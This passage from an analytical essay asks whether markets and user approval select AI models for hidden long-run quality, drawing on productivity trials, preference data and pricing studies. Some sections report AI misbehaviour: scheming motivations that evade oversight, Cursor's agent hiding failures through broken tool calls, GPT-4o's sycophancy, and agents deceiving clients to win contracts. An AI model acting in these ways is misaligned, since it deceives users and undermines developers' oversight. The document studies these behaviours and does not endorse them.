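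The Azure data are the best check on this from more established firms, but they end in June 2025 and cover mostly OpenAI models, so they can show how many models a firm uses but not how readily large firms switch from one AI company to another. A bank that has spent months getting one model through its security and legal reviews is unlikely to replace it every six weeks.

Replacement can be even faster in consumer apps than on a gateway, because the company that runs the app chooses the default model and can move hundreds of millions of people to a new one in a day. Few of them will have compared the two. The old model's share falls to almost nothing because its own developer decided to replace it, and the developer may have looked at test scores, running costs, user ratings or complaints. These users affect which models survive mainly through what the developer measures about them.

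## Which traits a buyer can observe

Customers who choose their own model can act only on what they notice. A large number of outcomes (premise 3) therefore supports the argument for markets only where someone observes those outcomes.

### Three kinds of quality

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson (1970) separated search qualities, which buyers can check before they pay, from experience qualities, which they learn about by using the product. Shoppers can compare the prices of two brands of tinned tuna on the shelf, but they have to eat the tuna to find out which tastes better. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even afterwards, or only at great expense. A patient who has had an appendix removed feels the same whether or not it was diseased, so they have to trust the surgeon.

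A coding agent has traits of all three kinds.

| Kind | Examples | How a buyer finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price per token, published benchmark scores, how much text the agent can take in | Reading the price list and documentation |
| Experience | Whether the code runs, speed, tone, the cost of a finished task | Using the agent for a few days |
| Credence | Security flaws nobody has exploited, time saved compared with working without the agent, whether another design would have been better | A specialist audit or a controlled experiment, if at all |

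Maintainability is harder to classify as an experience or a credence quality. Darby and Karni noted that the distinction is unclear when use reveals a quality only after a long time. Vercel's figures suggested that models on its gateway lose half their share in six to eleven weeks. At that rate, if customers take a year to discover that code is hard to maintain, the model that wrote it has already lost at least 96% of its share, and the discovery comes too late to affect most of its sales.

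A firm that follows an AI system's ten-year business plan can see that the plan made money, but not what another system's plan would have earned over the same ten years. The firm can therefore never observe part of the plan's value.

Which traits are observable also depends on the buyer. An experienced programmer may spot a poor design the same day, while a shop owner who ordered a website can't. A firm with thousands of similar tasks can try two agents on them and measure traits that a single user has to take on trust.

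Having many buyers corrects random errors in judging results, but not errors that favor the worse system. In the first section's example, telling a 52% success rate from a 50% one took about 5,000 results per system. If buyers misjudge 30% of results at random, the gap they see shrinks to 0.8 points and they need about 31,000 results per system, which a large market can supply. But if the worse system's failures are harder to notice, buyers might mistake 10% of them for successes, compared with 5% of the better system's failures. They would then see a success rate of 55.0% for the worse system and 54.4% for the better one, and more results would make them more confident in the wrong ranking.

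### Where developers put their effort

Hidden qualities also affect what developers work on. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) analysed an employee who divides effort between two tasks when the employer can measure only one. If effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, stronger rewards for the measured task lead the employee to do less of the unmeasured one. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. An employer can then do better by paying a fixed wage, if the employee would do a reasonable amount of both tasks anyway.

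An AI developer's reward is sales. Suppose a developer has ten engineering teams, $v$ working on visible quality and $h$ on hidden quality, and sales are proportional to $\sqrt{v} + p\sqrt{h}$, where $p$ measures how strongly hidden quality affects sales. The most profitable split has $h = p^2v$, so as $p$ falls, effort on hidden quality falls faster than $p$ does. If $p$ is 1, five teams work on hidden quality. If $p$ is 0.5, two do, and if $p$ is 0.1, hidden quality gets about a tenth of one team.

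The fixed wage has no obvious equivalent in the AI market, because no single buyer sets the developer's pay. Thousands of customers would have to agree to stop rewarding the traits they can observe. But rewarding those traits diverts effort from the others only if the two kinds of work compete. Research that improves both quick coding and long-range planning would avoid the problem.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

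How much time an AI tool saves is a credence quality for most users, because they do each job only once, either with the tool or without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared programmers' beliefs about the time saved with measurements from a randomized trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers in the trial had worked for an average of five years on their open-source projects, which were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code.

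The developers listed real tasks they needed to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and recorded their screens as they worked.

| | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
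|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

A task that would have taken developers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they thought it had taken about 80. Their error was specific to the AI's effect, since their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI.

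Many of the developers kept using Cursor anyway, and some said that working with AI took less effort. Becker and colleagues couldn't establish whether they were trading speed for ease. If they were, keeping the tool was reasonable, but a market of such users selects for tools that make work feel easy, and only indirectly for tools that save time.

The trial is weaker evidence about competition between models because it compared AI with no AI. Users who overrate every model by the same amount can still rank the models correctly. The sample was also small, the developers knew their code unusually well, and the models are long out of date.

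*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the ten developers who had been in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) calls these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. As the tools became more popular, it became harder to find a comparison group.

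METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project hardly needs. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

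Buyers choosing between models would learn more from a direct comparison, which METR piloted in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned people to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result. An eight-hour test works for this task because anyone can measure a program's running time immediately, but it couldn't show which model makes better ten-year plans.

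Inside a company, the person who benefits from a tool may not be the one who deals with its drawbacks. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of coding, meetings and project work from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more changes needed revision. Software output rose by less than coding productivity. A programmer asked to recommend an agent would see the faster coding, while a manager looking at the whole process could also see the extra review time. These effects are experience qualities, which the firm can observe by using the agent, but only if someone collects the figures.

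### What users reward in an answer

Users notice some differences in skill between models. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analyses about 242,000 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The comparisons date from mid-2024 and from April to July 2025. Caoui estimated how much the average user values each feature of an answer and of the model that wrote it, allowing tastes to vary with the prompt.

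Models that do well on benchmarks won more votes, but presentation mattered too. Including a table increased votes about as much as six extra points on a 100-point index of benchmark scores, and a tentative tone reduced them by about the same amount. Making an answer longer by one standard deviation, or roughly 1,200 tokens, increased votes about as much as 20 extra points, although Caoui cautions that longer answers may also be more complete.

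Caoui then estimated how much better off users were with the models of July 2025 than with those of July 2024. If people choose the best model for each prompt, the gain is 38%. To find the part due to intelligence (benchmark scores, reasoning ability and how much text a model can take in), Caoui estimated what the gain would have been if the 2025 models had kept the average style of 2024. Intelligence accounts for 61% of the gain, and tone, readability and formatting account for the rest. The share due to intelligence is 71% for coding and 56% for practical advice.

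These estimates partly support the argument for markets, because people who don't know which model they are reading still tend to prefer the more capable one. But they vote within minutes of reading the answer, before anyone has followed the advice. The preference against tentative answers is a particular problem for long-horizon work, where an honest adviser must often say the outcome is uncertain. Caoui's data don't show whether the hedging was justified. LMArena's users are also more technical than most and pay nothing to switch models, so real customers may weigh these features differently.

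### When an AI does the buying

Handing the choice to an AI could solve part of the problem, since software can read every offer and doesn't get tired. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. AI agents acting for up to 100 customers dealt with agents acting for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that met all of the customer's requirements. It could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. If a purchase missed any requirement, the customer still paid for it but got no value from it.

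With an ideal search tool that returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. The most balanced case was GPT-4.1 choosing contractors, where the first offer won 60% of the time and the third won 13.3%.

Bansal and colleagues tested how the order of offers affected agents' choices. The experiment didn't compare a poor early offer with a good late one, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that a fast reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much as quality. If the offers were equally good, customers lost nothing when agents took the first. Another of their experiments is better evidence of harm. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, the value they obtained for customers fell by 4% for GPT-4o,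 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the longer list.

Sellers could also fake qualities that a buyer can't check. Invented awards and customer reviews brought businesses more payments from two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All these models are at least a year old, and their successors may choose better. The agents also had no chance to learn from earlier purchases, so the experiment can't show whether bad experiences would have improved their choices.

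### Motivations that produce the same behaviour

Some traits would stay hidden even from a buyer who watched everything an AI did. In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the behavioral selection model. It starts from the fact that training strengthens whatever computations inside an AI produce rewarded behaviour. They define a motivation as a computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to a certain result. They use the word to predict what the AI will do, without claiming that it has feelings.

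Mallen and Shlegeris's main example is a coding agent trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a program that estimates how people would rate the work. They draw this as a chain of causes. The agent's actions affect the tests and the score, which determine the reward. The reward determines which computations still influence the agent after release, and that influence has further effects on the world. A motivation does well in training if pursuing its goal also raises the reward.

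Several very different motivations can earn equally high reward. An AI system may aim at the reward itself. It may instead aim at something far in the future, such as long-run power, and seek reward in order to remain in use until then, which Mallen and Shlegeris call scheming. Or it may have what they call a kludge, a bundle of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the rater, that together happen to earn the maximum reward. An agent that aims to write correct code, as the developer wanted, can earn less reward than any of these if some tests are wrong.

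Suppose 5 of 100 tests demand an incorrect result and the reward model slightly overrates code with confident comments. The rewards might then look like this, with the tests counted as a fraction.

| Motivation | Tests passed | Score | Reward | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 | Writes correct code |
| Reward | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 | Does whatever seems likely to be rewarded |
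| Long-run power | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 | Seeks resources and evades oversight when it can |
| Kludge | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 | Much as in training, but hard to predict in new situations |

If each motivation's influence grows in proportion to its reward, and correct code starts with 70% of the influence and the other three motivations with 10% each, then after 20 rounds correct code has 31% and the others have 23% each. Selection has shifted influence away from the intended motivation but hasn't changed the influence of the other three relative to each other. If one of them had started with twice the influence of another, it would still have twice as much.

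Which of the three prevails therefore depends on factors other than reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare these factors to the prior in Bayesian inference (the probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence). The factors conflict. A single general goal may be simpler to encode than many habits, but habits need less reasoning to act on. There are also far more possible long-run goals than ways of wanting reward, which might favour scheming. One commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn.

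Extra testing before release changes which motivations a released AI is likely to have, though not always for the better. For example, a developer can credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants reward accepts and reveals its motivation, but one that wants to be released has a reason to refuse, so such tests could leave the better-hidden motivations in place. Examining the model's internal computations might detect those too, because an AI may have little control over how they look, but current methods may not be reliable enough.

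Mallen and Shlegeris concede that many things could override this kind of selection. Current AI models often don't find the behaviour that would earn the most reward, so habits from the first stage of training persist. An early penalty can stop a model from ever trying a trick that would later have earned reward. In a follow-up, Mallen added that their account leaves out reflection, in which an AI reasons about its own goals and revises them, and that this might be the main influence on its motivations. AI systems that share memories could also pass ideas to one another after release, much as people in a culture do.

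The model is about training, but the same reasoning applies to buyers. Suppose two AI advisers write equally convincing ten-year plans, one by working out what makes firms succeed and the other by working out what managers like to read. As long as buyers judge the plans by reading them, both advisers sell equally well. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a similar case in training, where developers want a distant result they can't yet measure, so they reward steps that look promising to them. The AI then learns to produce good long-run results only to the extent that the developers can recognise promising steps.

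## Selection by immediate approval and sales

Companies that run AI products can measure what users like within minutes, and they use the results to decide which version of a model to keep. Their main tool is the A/B test, in which the company gives different versions to two random groups of users and compares how they respond. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Patterns of use include retention, the share of users who come back.

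Split tests can detect very small differences. Suppose about half of users return the next day. With 80,000 users in each group, a difference of half a percentage point would be twice its standard error, and the company would have the result a day later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the test would need only about one in 3,000 of them.

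Developers can also train on the same responses. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval, and the weight on each one shapes the finished model. User approval can therefore affect both what training produces and which candidate the company releases. A split test is a poor check on a model that training has already pushed towards pleasing users, because the test also favours models that please users.

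### Retraining within hours

The fastest published examples come from Cursor, the code editor that most developers in METR's first trial used. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains the model on these choices. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

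$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%.

The method needs user responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can take the next training step. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users benefited mainly from fewer unwanted interruptions.

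Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. That would allow about 1,750 versions a year, compared with fewer than four at Moonshot's 100-day interval. Before each release, Cursor runs its own tests to check that the new version hasn't become much worse at anything. In split tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

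The model also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward.

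Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users have work to finish and are less forgiving than a benchmark. This is convincing for faults that show up while someone is working. But feedback on Composer's edits arrives within an hour, too soon for poor maintainability to show. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, returning to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer, but users would judge a complete result.

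### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, owed much of its popularity to training on users' approval. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. People who had worked on the model told the Wall Street Journal that early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected in LMArena's votes. They also said the approach greatly increased the number of daily users (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*; reposted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*).

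In April 2025 OpenAI had many candidates for the next ChatGPT update, each with a slightly different training recipe. It narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then ran split tests. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. This account comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

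The update's training added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened its main reward signal. That signal had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them to please them.

Results from automatic tests before the launch were generally good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and validated the user too readily. OpenAI weighed the impressions of a few experts against favourable figures from users and released the update.

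The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising everything. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model.

Public criticism thus reversed the result of the split test within four days, which is good evidence that immediate approval doesn't always determine which version is kept. But people could recognise this fault from a single screenshot, which they couldn't do with a bad ten-year plan. The complaints also don't prove that the average user disliked the update, since they came from the most vocal users.

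The correction was also incomplete. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it dated from late March and was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI didn't restore an even earlier version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Some of the flattery survived because it came with these useful skills, much like the correlated responses described earlier.

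Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. OpenAI says it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Retention covers a longer period than a thumbs-up, but a company that selects for it still can't assume that it is selecting for users' wellbeing. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

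### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less agreeable and, according to outside experts, safer for people in distress. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, longer than any other model except possibly the original ChatGPT. Many users protested the change, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

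The protesters had reasons besides liking the model's flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model's particular behaviour, and about 27% described emotional attachment. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the protest's hashtag and found that people also objected to how OpenAI had managed the change. Both samples came from the model's strongest supporters, so neither shows how common these views were among users.

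Attachment to a chatbot isn't proof of harm. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a clinical psychologist says a friendly chatbot might help socially isolated people practise their social skills. Some users began training other models with GPT-4o's help to replace it, so it had successors that its developer hadn't planned.

OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because most users didn't pay for ChatGPT and so couldn't choose it. OpenAI also said that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, so the newer models kept part of what users had liked about GPT-4o.

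Competition added to the pressure. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "better use of user signals" in training. OpenAI says it now limits the influence of those signals and balances them with expert review.

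### Ratings before and after people act

Users usually give a thumbs-up, like a vote on LMArena, before they have acted on the answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. About 0.08% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because Claude sycophantically agreed with what the user already believed.

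Conversations with the potential for distortion had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline, but rates were below the baseline when users appeared to have adopted moral judgements or taken actions against their own values. This suggests that users can correct their ratings once they see the consequences, which the argument for markets depends on. It also suggests that earlier ratings reward the wrong answers. Many users never return to say that they regret following the advice, so a company that counts ratings will receive far more early ones than late ones.

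### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when sales or votes are the only training signal. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different personalities, then explained what they thought of each version and chose one.

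El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table gives the results for this variant, with each trained model competing against its original version. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against their sources for misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages, before and after |
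|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

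These results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but those figures come from different models. If Llama wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, its 14.0% rise amounts to only about three extra deceptive pitches, which could easily be chance. Qwen's rise on social media would be about 32 extra posts, and it is the only increase in the table that is clearly too large to be chance.

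El and Zou compared their simulated audience with human participants in one case, and the results closely matched. The human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), and the simulated audience preferred it in 55.9%. The experiment didn't cover what happens after a sale. The audience saw only the messages and never received the product, so nobody could return a watch case that wasn't silicone or warn other buyers about it.

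### Agents that adapt to win contracts

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner from the agents' public statements alone. It also served as an auditor that could see the private profiles and count false claims. After a session, an agent reviewed it, including its opponent's moves, and rewrote its instructions once.

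When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models' average win rate rose from 6% to 37% after the rewrite, and the share of their turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 48% to 63%. Extra lying probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the win rate increased about sixfold and the share of deceptive turns by only about a third. Even before the rewrite, the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions.

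Ying and colleagues also told some agents to favour truthful strategies when they revised their instructions. With this guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 also made more false claims per session than agents without the guidance, though in a smaller share of their turns, so the result doesn't clearly show whether honesty can win. Agents told to favour deception did better in new situations. For two of the models, the strategies revised this way won every contest in nine unfamiliar scenarios. One of those models, Qwen3-Max, won 67% when told to favour honesty instead.

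*Evolving Deception* calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rival strategy could spread once nearly every agent used it. The experiment can't establish this, because each agent revised its instructions only once. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the changes came from individual agents rewriting their own instructions, not from selection in a population. The simulation also doesn't model long-term reputation. If a real contractor lies about when it can finish, the client finds out within months because the work is late.

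### Users who copy the most successful assistant

Selection can also go wrong when users know exactly how well each assistant has done for them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played games in groups. Each user chose one of three models and told it to be either selfish or collective (to favour the good of the group). The model then wrote a fixed strategy as a program. After several games, each user compared payoffs with one random peer and might copy that peer's model and instruction. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had done equally well, and rose to at most 73% if the peer had done better.

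In the public goods game, players choose in each of 20 rounds whether to keep one unit or contribute it. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among all players. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half of each unit and so loses 0.5. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back only 2/64 and loses 0.97. Everyone is still better off if all contribute. In the collective risk game, the group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a shared resource such as a forest, and heavy harvesting leaves less for later rounds.

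The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Users choosing collective, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Users choosing collective, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
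| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In large groups, selfish assistants took over and everyone did badly. Small groups did better partly because some happened to contain only cooperative assistants, which earned enough that others copied them.

The common pool game is the most relevant to long-horizon competence. Payoffs cover all 20 rounds, so users see the later losses from overharvesting before they decide whom to copy. But the whole group shares those losses, while the extra harvest goes to one user. Even when users have complete information about long-run results, the market therefore doesn't select for good long-run management if other people bear most of the losses from bad decisions. Willis and colleagues leave out brand loyalty and switching costs, which would slow the copying. Their players are also anonymous, so nobody can build a reputation for restraint.

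## Selection by price

Buyers can see a model's price before they use it, so price can affect sales sooner than user approval does. Developers can also change a price overnight without retraining the model. Price's effect on which models spread depends on how many models buyers consider good enough and on what developers give up to make a model cheap.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

The lowest price for a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 over two years, or about 32-fold a year, according to Demirer and colleagues. They grouped models by benchmark score and followed the cheapest one in each group.

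AI prices fall more slowly when measured by the cost of finished work than by the price per token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each model's token price by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. Many newer models reason at length before answering, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate of 10- to 1,000-fold used prices per token and started a year earlier, when prices may have been falling unusually fast.

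Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models into three price tiers and found much slower declines. Prices took 1.10 years to halve in the economy tier and 1.55 years in the middle tier, and flagship prices showed no clear trend. But a model that becomes much cheaper moves into a lower tier, so these figures understate how fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
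|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | about 32-fold |
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | 10- to 1,000-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Du, economy tier | Models under $0.50 per million input tokens | 1.9-fold |
| Du, middle tier | Models from $0.50 to $5 | 1.6-fold |

The average price customers pay is a different measure, because it also changes when they switch models. On OpenRouter it fell 84% between early January and late November 2026. YipitData, a market-data firm, put the fall by the end of March at about 15%, so most of it came after that.

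Switching to cheaper models seems to explain much of the 84%. In the week of 5 January, agents on OpenRouter paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens and people paid $0.82. By the week of 9 November, agents paid $0.12 and people paid $0.41. Both groups face the same price lists, so changes in list prices alone are unlikely to have cut the average by 88% for agents and by half for people. Agents' operators probably moved to cheaper models and made more use of caching, in which a host stores text the model has already read and charges less to reuse it. In the Price equation, moves between models count as selection for low prices, and cuts to existing models' prices belong in the transmission term.

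### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues separated three causes of falling prices. Anyone with the hardware can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They therefore treated the fall in open-weight prices as technical progress, and any extra fall among other models as the effect of competition on profit margins. They then removed the effect of better hardware, which cuts the cost of a given amount of computing by about 30% a year. The table applies this method to their figures for GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

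| Yearly fall in cost | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and model design | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The competition row is the least certain, because the margins of error for the open-weight models and for all models overlap heavily. "Algorithms" is a broad category that includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of 671 billion, which cuts the computing per token about 18-fold.

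Du attributes almost none of the fall in prices to hardware and slightly more than 100% of it to a residual, which Du interprets as better software and design, but the residual could also include shrinking profit margins. Du's own account gives competition a large role from May 2024, when DeepSeek and OpenAI both released much cheaper models. Du chose that date because it gave the sharpest break in the data, which makes the break look more statistically significant than it is.

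Competition among the companies that host models is easier to observe. The number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and 14 open-weight models each had at least ten hosts. Weighted by use, 10.5% of open-weight prices changed in a given week, compared with 0.9% of closed-model prices. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models never changed price after launch.

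OpenAI broke that pattern on 30 July 2026, when it cut the price of Luna, the cheapest of the three versions of GPT-5.6, by 80% and that of mid-range Terra by 20%. It had launched all three versions three weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* reports one improvement that lowered the cost of serving the model by 20% and another that made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together these would save about 30%, so the rest of Luna's cut came from other savings or a thinner margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI used Sol, the strongest version, to find some of the savings (Willison, 2026), so a model's engineering skill can help lower prices within its own family.

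### A discount that worked as an experiment

OpenAI also offered Luna and Terra at half price through OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August. Combined with the cuts to OpenAI's list prices, this made Luna 90% cheaper than at launch and Terra 60% cheaper. Sol stayed at full price, so its usage shows roughly what would have happened without a discount. The token figures below come from OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, and the other columns are calculated from them. (The Jevons paradox is the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it.)

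| Model | Price, launch = 1 | Daily tokens, before = 1 | Spending, before = 1 | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.10 | 13.8 | 1.4 | −1.1 |
| Terra | 0.40 | 5.6 | 2.2 | −1.9 |
| Sol | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.1 | |

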